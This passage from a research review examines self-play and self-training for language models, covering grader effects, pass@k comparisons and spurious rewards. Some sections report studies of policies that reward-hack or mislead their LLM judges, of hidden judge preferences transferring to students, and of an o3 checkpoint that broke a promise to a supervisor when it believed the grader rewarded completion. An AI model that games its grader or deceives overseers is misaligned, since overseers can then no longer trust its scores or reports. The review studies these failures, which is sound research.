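R-Diverse's advantage over R-Zero was much smaller when Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Diverse themselves. Its best score over five rounds was 49.8, against 49.1 for R-Zero. Their tests of R-Quest suggest that validity matters more than novelty for avoiding collapse. Over ten rounds, the version without validity checks eventually collapsed, while the version without novelty checks declined mildly and stayed above the starting model.

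Neither property guarantees that a problem is useful, as the convoluted Lean problems in Bailey and colleagues' experiments showed. Rising rewards don't guarantee useful problems either. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), rewards rose over nine iterations while the estimated amount of learnable structure in the tasks fluctuated.

An average over several runs can also mislead, because it can keep rising even if each run improved only once, at a different time. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) avoids this problem by repeating one training recipe in four separate lineages and counting a lineage as a success only if all three of its generations improve. None of the R-Zero variants has been tested this strictly.

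### A plateau in search agents

Self-play can also stall when each round brings in outside information. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The proposer starts from a document, runs searches, and writes a question whose answer it has found. A teacher, a slowly updated copy of the solver, is given the proposer's search path and guides the solver token by token. Dr. Zero, the comparison method, rewards the solver only for correct final answers. The table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks.

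| Model | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Dr. Zero | 31.4% | 34.6% | 35.0% |
| | π-Play | 35.5% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dr. Zero | 36.4% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| | π-Play | 37.8% | 38.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Dr. Zero | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| | π-Play | 36.4% | 39.0% | 40.0% |

The teacher's guidance sped up learning without adding rounds. On Qwen3-4B, one round of π-Play beat three rounds of Dr. Zero, but progress stopped after the second round. The other two models still improved in round three, but by less than in round two. On Qwen3-8B, the first round of π-Play was almost 3 points behind Dr. Zero's final result, although Zhang and colleagues write that the first round already matches or beats it.

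*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third iteration, after which further training added little or lowered the score. Self-training on voted answers stalls at a similar point.

Qwen3-4B's average accuracy stayed flat between rounds two and three because gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 3.6 points on the three benchmarks that require one fact. On the four that require combining several facts, it rose by 0.2 points on one and fell by 1.0, 2.2 and 6.4 on the others. The largest fall was on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so it amounts to eight answers and could be chance. If the pattern is real, the third round made the model better at simple searches and worse at the multi-step ones that the teacher's guidance had helped most.

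## Experiments on what a model takes from its grader

A model can become more accurate than the source of its training labels, at least when it is the more capable of the two. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had a weak model label examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a stronger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the stronger one had closed:

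share of gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after fine-tuning on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that let the student keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels raised this to nearly 80%. But on the task closest to RLAIF, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. GPT-4 probably succeeded where it did because it had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the weak labels mainly specified the task.

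Later work removed the supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) searched for a set of labels that were mutually consistent according to a model, then fine-tuned that same model on them. The resulting model did as well on TruthfulQA and on judging answers to GSM8K problems as one fine-tuned on correct labels.

In RLAIF the grader is often stronger than the policy, and gains made under a stronger grader are weak evidence for reinforcement learning itself. Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers and continues with reinforcement learning on a critic's preferences. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the teacher was often GPT-3.5 and the critic GPT-4, so the second stage might help only because it brings in a better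 model. When they used GPT-4 as the teacher too, supervised fine-tuning alone outperformed existing two-stage pipelines. A stronger critic can't explain every gain, however, since Lee and colleagues' policy also improved with a judge of its own size.

### Graders with different amounts of knowledge

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, varied how much the grader knew and measured what the student picked up from it. They ran 814 training runs with two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each run trained the student on 750 factual questions from one of three datasets and tested it on about 750 others. The student had to answer from memory or reply "I don't know".

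An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. With an accurate grader, answering therefore pays only when the student is more likely to be right than wrong. The graders included:

- an answer key
- five open models of roughly the students' size, which saw only the question and the answer
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, also without the correct answer
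- one of the small judges with the correct answer in its prompt
- the student's own majority vote from before training
- artificial graders with errors that Yue and Vance placed by hand

Training with GRPO lasted 120 steps. Training with the answer key raised Qwen's average score on new questions from the PopQA dataset from 65.3 to 71.4, where a right answer scores 100, "I don't know" scores 50 and a wrong answer scores 0. But Qwen never abstained sensibly before training, so this gain alone doesn't show that it learned anything about the facts from the grader.

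### The 32-sample comparison

Yue and Vance compared each trained student with a simple rule applied to the untrained one. The untrained student answers every question 32 times, then says "I don't know" to the questions on which its answers agree least, abstaining exactly as often as the trained student does. If the grader had taught the student which answers to trust, the trained student should choose when to abstain better than this rule does.

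The table gives the results for new questions, averaged over students and datasets. The middle columns count changed answers per hundred questions.

| Trained with | Wrong answers turned right | Right answers turned wrong | Score relative to the 32-sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Small judge with the correct answer | 1.9 | 1.1 | +1.0 |
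| Student's own vote | 0.8 | 1.1 | −1.4 |

No grader clearly beat the rule, because the intervals around both positive results include zero. Training the student on its own vote also changed some of its answers, although the vote gave it no new facts. Yue and Vance therefore subtract the vote's net effect from each of the other graders' net effects. This leaves a benefit of 0.4 answers per hundred for the answer key, 0.8 for Sonnet and 1.2 for the judge with the correct answer.

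A knowledgeable grader could have helped most by teaching the student to notice its confident mistakes. Trained students refused 24% to 45% of the wrong answers that at least 20 of the 32 samples had agreed on, while the rule dropped at most 26%. But they also refused confident right answers, which were six times as common as confident wrong ones. At that ratio, refusing 5% of the confident right answers cancels the benefit of refusing 30% of the confident wrong ones.

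Training still saved a lot of computation. It sharpened the student's decision about whether to answer, so the student could do with one answer what had previously taken 32.

The student also did not carry the grader's mistakes about particular answers over to new questions. In one test, an artificial grader rewarded a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a scrambling function that no student could predict. After training, the grader rewarded 83% to 85% of the student's wrong answers to the training questions, so the student had memorised which wrong answers were rewarded. On new questions, the grader rewarded 35% to 36% of its wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

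### From a few rejections to a whole category

Errors spread much further when they affected a recognisable kind of question. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the 270 former states in a test set, which included Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training with a strict Qwen judge, it replied "I don't know" to 98% of those 187 questions, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day states.

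A few of the judge's verdicts caused this. Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for a former state's capital. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge's knowledge of these states was not especially poor. It gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the Roman Republic's capital, but its threshold for acceptance was above 98%.

Yue and Vance set the threshold so high because lenient judges accepted too many wrong answers, and students trained with them never learned to abstain. But a strict judge can also reject many right answers. If a share ρ of the student's answers are right and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones, however well it can tell right from wrong. About 83% of Llama's answers were right on this dataset and the strict judge accepted about 37%, so it had to reject more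 than half of the right answers. It rejected a larger share of right answers on questions about former states because its confidence was lowest on those questions.

To confirm that those 12 answers mattered, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts into a fixed grader, then changed only the verdicts on the 12. The table shows how many capitals of former states the students had known but refused to give afterwards, averaged over two runs.

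| Correct training answers rejected | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

The effect doesn't require an unusually strict grader. In a similar test, the grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did, yet Llama's refusals rose from 5% to 90% when the grader rejected all 12 instead of none.

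The student can also exaggerate differences in how often its judge rejects correct answers. A strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states, compared with 46% for present-day states. The Llama students it trained refused to name 89% of the former-state capitals they had known, but only 5% of the present-day ones. Combining judges didn't help, because they tended to reject the same correct answers. When trained on the majority vote of five strict judges, Qwen refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused 95%.

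The students had retained the facts. When Yue and Vance prevented Llama from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused under the Qwen judge. Total accuracy and the overall abstention rate were similar to those of a student trained with equally strict random rejections, so a developer watching only these numbers would have missed the lost category.

Yue and Vance did one training run rather than a series of generations, but such a loss could be hard to reverse. If a successor attempted an answer to such a question in only 2% of its samples, a group of eight would contain an attempt about 15% of the time. In the other groups, every response would be "I don't know", so GRPO would provide no training signal, even with a better grader.

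### Replacing the grader with the student's own vote

If so little of a grader's knowledge reaches new questions, a grader without that knowledge should work almost as well. Yue and Vance tested this by having the untrained student answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer became the answer key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

Training on these votes gave scores only 0.2 points lower than training on the answer key, averaged over both students and all three datasets. The students refused only about a tenth of the former-state capitals they had known. None of the 18 runs collapsed, but they lasted only 120 steps, which is short compared with the voting runs that collapsed elsewhere. The votes also stayed fixed throughout training, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by making its later answers more uniform.

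The near tie makes the vote look better than it was, because one of the answer keys was poor. On the NQ-open dataset, grading with the key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, often because they were worded differently. Llama ended up below its untrained score there, and in four of its six runs Qwen learned to answer "I don't know" to every question. Students trained with the vote outscored those trained with the key on that dataset, but were 1.2 points behind on average on the other two. Across all three datasets, Sonnet's students scored 2.0 points higher than the vote's, and students of the judge with the correct answers scored higher still. A grader's knowledge therefore helped somewhat, but most of the benefit of training didn't depend on it.

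The vote also requires a suitable threshold. Qwen was so overconfident on the TriviaQA dataset that even when 29 of its 32 answers agreed, they were right only half the time. The standard threshold of 20 rewarded many wrong answers, and the student scored 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 removed the difference, but a developer would need some questions with known answers to discover that.

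### From facts to reasoning

Factual questions may be where a student gains least from its grader's knowledge. Knowing the capital of Kazakhstan doesn't help with the capital of Peru, whereas a method that solves one equation can solve many others. In TTRL, training on one mathematics benchmark improved accuracy on others. Song and colleagues also found almost no generation-verification gap on factual questions, even for models that had a large gap on sudoku. The one answer in a hundred that knowledge adds on factual questions is therefore not a good estimate of what it would add in mathematics or programming.

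The students also had no room to reason, because the prompt asked for a few words without an explanation and answers were limited to 32 tokens. One exception suggests that this matters. When an OLMo judge favoured longer answers on NQ-open, Llama learned to reply in full sentences and got right a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. Some of this gain may be an artefact, since any reply that contains the right phrase counts as correct, but the preference for longer answers did carry over to new questions. In mathematics, a habit such as writing out intermediate steps could carry over in the same way and help with most problems.

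Yue and Vance also used an unusually strong drift penalty. Its weight was 0.2, nominally 200 times what Shafayat and colleagues used for voting on mathematics. Without the penalty, the students changed between 22% and 94% of their answers to new questions, and in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell by half. A weaker penalty might let students learn more of what the judge knows, but they would also pick up more of its errors.

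Loss of a category seems more likely than factual knowledge to have a counterpart in reasoning, because the student only needs to recognise a pattern. For example, a judge that rejected most correct proofs by contradiction might teach the student to stop writing them. Nobody appears to have tested this. Yue and Vance ran one experiment outside factual questions, on a task about refusing requests, but it was inconclusive because the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories.

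### Preferences hidden in a judge's scores

A student can pick up a judge's preference even when the student's answers have nothing to do with that preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a small student wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge scored them. The judge had been made to prefer one animal, for example by an instruction that it loves elephants. The student never saw anything the judge wrote. Kim and Choi compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal, and in 17 of 48 settings the student's preferences shifted detectably towards its own judge's animal.

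In the number lists, the judge's preference reached the student through the size of the numbers. Depending on its favourite animal, a judge gave slightly higher scores to larger or smaller numbers, and training on those scores also changed how likely the student was to name each animal. The effects were small. Kim and Choi give the example of a shift that changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several of the 17 settings the student's sampled answers didn't measurably change.

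The judge was usually a copy of the student's own starting model. When it came from another model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer. Loops in which a model grades itself may therefore be the most prone to such transfer. Kim and Choi also used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these traits appeared in the students' answers.

### Policies that fool their judges

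A student can also learn its judge's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b score answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores, then used these small judges to grade other policies during training. gpt-oss-120b also evaluated the policies, so the researchers could compare the reward in training with the score that the small judges were supposed to predict.

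Some small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. With the immediate judges, every policy eventually showed severe reward hacking. The reward approached its maximum of 9, but the large judge's score rose at first and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a drift penalty didn't prevent it either.

Policies trained with reasoning judges seemed to do much better. The large judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. But when Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B policy, they found that it had learned to write text that misled the judge about its quality instead of doing what the user had asked, and it did this in every answer. They rewrote the large judge's instructions several times to warn against this, but it still gave the answers high scores.

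Agreement between the small and large judges on a fixed set of answers did not predict which kind of failure would occur. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the large judge | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate score | 87.8 | Large judge's score rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoned, without copying the large judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking, low scores from the large judge |
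| 4 billion, reasoned, after copying the large judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores from the large judge, won by misleading it |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point. A test on existing answers measures how well a judge handles ordinary text, but training pushes a policy towards unusual text that the judge overrates. A plausible explanation for the last row is that the small judge had copied the large one's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit the small judge could also exploit the large one.

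The same Llama policy also received misleadingly high scores from a judge outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and o4-mini at 79.8%. In a separate run with a judge that compared pairs of answers, a Llama policy scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8%. By these scores, a model with 8 billion parameters far outperformed the small model that trained it and several of the strongest systems then available. This doesn't always happen, since the policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower on the benchmark. But most of the evidence for self-rewarding is a rise in AI-judged win rates over successive rounds, and that evidence needs support from human readers or tests with known solutions.

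### Learning to track the grader

A policy could also learn to work out what its grader wants and provide it, which is more general than learning one judge's weaknesses. This is hard to detect because a model trying to please the grader and one trying to do the task behave the same way whenever the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

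They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles, memos and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

gap = log-odds of the style when the grader prefers it − log-odds of the style when users prefer it

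The log-odds of a rate p are log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Using both copies cancels out any general bias toward one style. Giving the grader and users opposing preferences also matters, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably infer that users shared it.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, then checked whether the gap revealed which one. It did in nearly all cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They attribute this to incomplete training.

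They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly over users, leadership and the law. Gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tests, but small and mixed on two of the four main ones.

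Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described the grader as rewarding completion and OpenAI's leadership as demanding honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
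|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A test that tempted the model to falsify a report gave a similar result. The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply more dishonest.

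Later checkpoints might just be better at absorbing the documents, which could magnify a slight initial preference for the grader. The stable gaps between other authorities don't fully rule this out, because better absorption would have little to magnify where the model had no initial preference. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none accounts for the rise.

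The effect may also be specific to certain training runs. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks were more sensitive to the grader than the original models. With one coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

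In repeated training, a policy that learns to predict what its grader will accept is a problem even if its scores keep rising. It is more likely to find the grader's exploitable errors, which do more damage than random ones. If each generation is better at finding them than the last, the same grader becomes less reliable with every round.

### Why training might favour such a trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about training pressures with testable quantities.

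The update rule can make a trait more common even when nobody rewards it directly. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. One full update with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the model thinking about its grader by about 1.09. If the same advantage held on fresh questions each time, 50 updates would raise the share of attempts with this trait from 10% to about 90%.

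*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a model trains on a hundred equally common programming environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced in one update out of a hundred on average, whereas thinking about the grader could help in all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is diverse enough.

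Varying the tasks discourages narrow tricks and gives developers new problems when a loop would otherwise run out, but if the toy model is right, it could also favour a policy that attends to its grader. The strength of this effect in real training is uncertain. Comparing o3 with Olmo 3 doesn't settle it, because the two runs differ in much besides task variety.

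## Whether training exceeds what the earlier model could reach by repeated sampling

Reinforcement learning with a checker usually raises the share of problems that a model solves on its first attempt. To test whether the trained model also solves problems that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) cannot, researchers give the base model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. They then compare the two models' pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, as k grows.

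Suppose a test has equal numbers of type A and type B problems. The base model solves type A in 30% of its attempts and type B in 2%. The trained model solves type A in 90% of its attempts and never solves type B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training nearly tripled single-attempt accuracy, but the earlier model overtakes the trained one at seven attempts because the trained model can no longer solve type B problems, which make up half the test. This also limits the next round of training, because the model has little left to learn from type A and never produces a right answer to type B for a checker to reward. If training had instead raised accuracy on type B from 2% to 20%, the next round would have had far more successes to learn from.

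### Crossing curves in real models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They used six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and also tested programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts.

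The trained models solved few problems that the base models could not. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of 51 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and failed on four that its starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run over time, which is the closest they come to studying a series of generations. The table shows results on 821 competition problems not used in training.

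| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Each checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the last but solved fewer problems within 256 attempts. The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The final model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so sharpening could have raised it much further by making the base model's rare successes common. The run lost some of those successes instead.

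Some kinds of training do take a model beyond what its base model can reach by repeated sampling. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 outscored its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can supply new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning reuses those of the base model. They add that the base model already gave high probability to the solutions of the model trained by reinforcement learning, but they checked this on only two problems.

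### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts, and would almost certainly do so in 8,192. Real models don't guess uniformly, but luck could still make a base model look more capable than it is.

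Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for five of the six problems with a clear verdict. But reading can miss errors. The paper prints two base-model solutions as correct, and one of them adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The final answer is right because the two errors cancel.

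Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the curves also crossed in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test. Guessing is even less likely to produce a valid formal proof, but on one benchmark of formal proofs, miniF2F, the result was the opposite. The Lean prover trained with STP proved more of the problems in 128 attempts than its starting model did in 3,200.

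### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out existing ability, an uninformative reward might sometimes be enough. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The initial model's majority answer | 27.1 |
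| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models usually gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also found that TTRL, the majority-vote method, worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains with Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the evidence for self-training comes from Qwen models, so the results may not carry over to others.

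One explanation is that training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python code more often while it reasons, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the spurious rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. But if the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added only 8 points, and a rise to 100% fewer than 12. Writing code more often therefore can't account for the whole 21-point gain by itself.

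A later version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect of random rewards to the limit that GRPO places on each update. If the ratio of new to old probability may range from 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the upper limit, but it reaches the lower limit at 72%. Random rewards push it up and down equally often, but the limit restrains only the downward pushes, so common behaviour tends to become more common.

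Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results fit this, since the rewards not based on correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with such rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

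Neither explanation is settled. Gupta and Joshi also cite work that finds the bias from GRPO's limit too small to matter and reports gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied correct and random rewards to checkpoints from different points in a model's training. Early checkpoints barely improved with either kind of reward, while later ones improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. In mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. This suggests that random rewards help only once a model has combined its knowledge into abilities it can readily use.

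Memorised test answers also distort the comparison with repeated sampling. A base model that has memorised an answer will probably produce it at least once in 256 attempts, which makes any later gain look like sharpening. Weak baselines, by contrast, make training look better than it is. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that omitting the usual instruction to box the answer can substantially change the starting score of Qwen's mathematics models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model has worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

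### Prolonged training

One objection to Yue and colleagues is that their runs were too short. In work known as ProRL, NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes eight successive runs on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following. When progress stalled or scores fell, the researchers replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. When they extended the first run without this reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress.

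Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model often hadn't followed even on simple arithmetic. These scores are averages over individual attempts, so they don't show whether the trained model could solve problems that the starting model couldn't solve with repeated attempts.

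In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison. Several of them had worked on ProRL. For most of the 3,404 questions, they gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. In mathematics, the counts were 9 and 62.

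Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that solves a question once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so two equally good models would each solve some questions that the other missed. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were almost four losses for each gain.

Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96% on one hard graph-colouring task, but the earlier and trained models both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, the first version of the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training can therefore increase the range of problems a model can solve on some tasks while reducing it overall.

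In a separate run with another algorithm, Wu and colleagues counted the OlympiadBench problems that the model gained or lost the ability to solve within 256 attempts. At step 30, it had gained 13 problems and lost 22. By step 300, gains had fallen to 5 and losses had risen to 61, so further training in this run erased some early gains as well as older abilities.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 steps, but that progress resumed with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including a success, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. The paper's theory also suggests that small groups can lower the probability of correct tokens missing from the sample, and that larger groups reduce this effect. A plateau may therefore result from too little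 exploration, although continued gains in accuracy don't show how many new problems the model can solve.

### Combining known skills

The clearest evidence of new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know what the model has already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model what certain functions do to strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including chains longer than any in the reinforcement learning problems. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Neither next-token prediction on the same data nor reinforcement learning on single functions had any of these effects.

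Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue's result holds only where the base model already does well when given many attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tests this more directly, with a model pretrained only on simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. When the model was instead fine-tuned on its own correct answers, as in STaR, its performance improved faster at first but levelled off.

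Making each step more reliable can be enough to produce such a gain. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps, and a model gets each step right 70% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1.6 million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model solves the 40-step problem 13% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this compounding of errors to explain how models reach problems that were previously out of range. A later generation could then train on the 40-step problem directly, even though none of the individual steps were new.

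In theory, the standard update rule cannot raise an answer's probability from zero, but this ceiling rarely applies because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. In practice, improvement depends on whether training can find the answer and make it common.

Models don't always learn to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each one but usually failed when a problem needed both. They also scored close to zero on most problems that required a new strategy. This agrees with Yuan's finding that practice on single functions isn't enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan's work, because reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked only if the model had first seen two-part examples in supervised training. Those problems may have been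 too hard as a starting point, whereas Yuan's model could start with simple combinations.

Training on two-part problems can also help with real mathematics. In *Composition-RL* (2026), it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. But the comparison was with ordinary reinforcement learning, not with repeated sampling from the base model.

### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

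*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The researchers pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained it with GRPO on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

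On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were much too hard did not produce such gains.

The model also needed to have seen the subject matter in pretraining. When the problems had a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning failed if that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data but worked well at 1% or more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Yue's benchmarks mostly covered familiar material, on which the base model had little room to improve. They suggest retesting the model regularly and moving on to harder problems as they come within reach.

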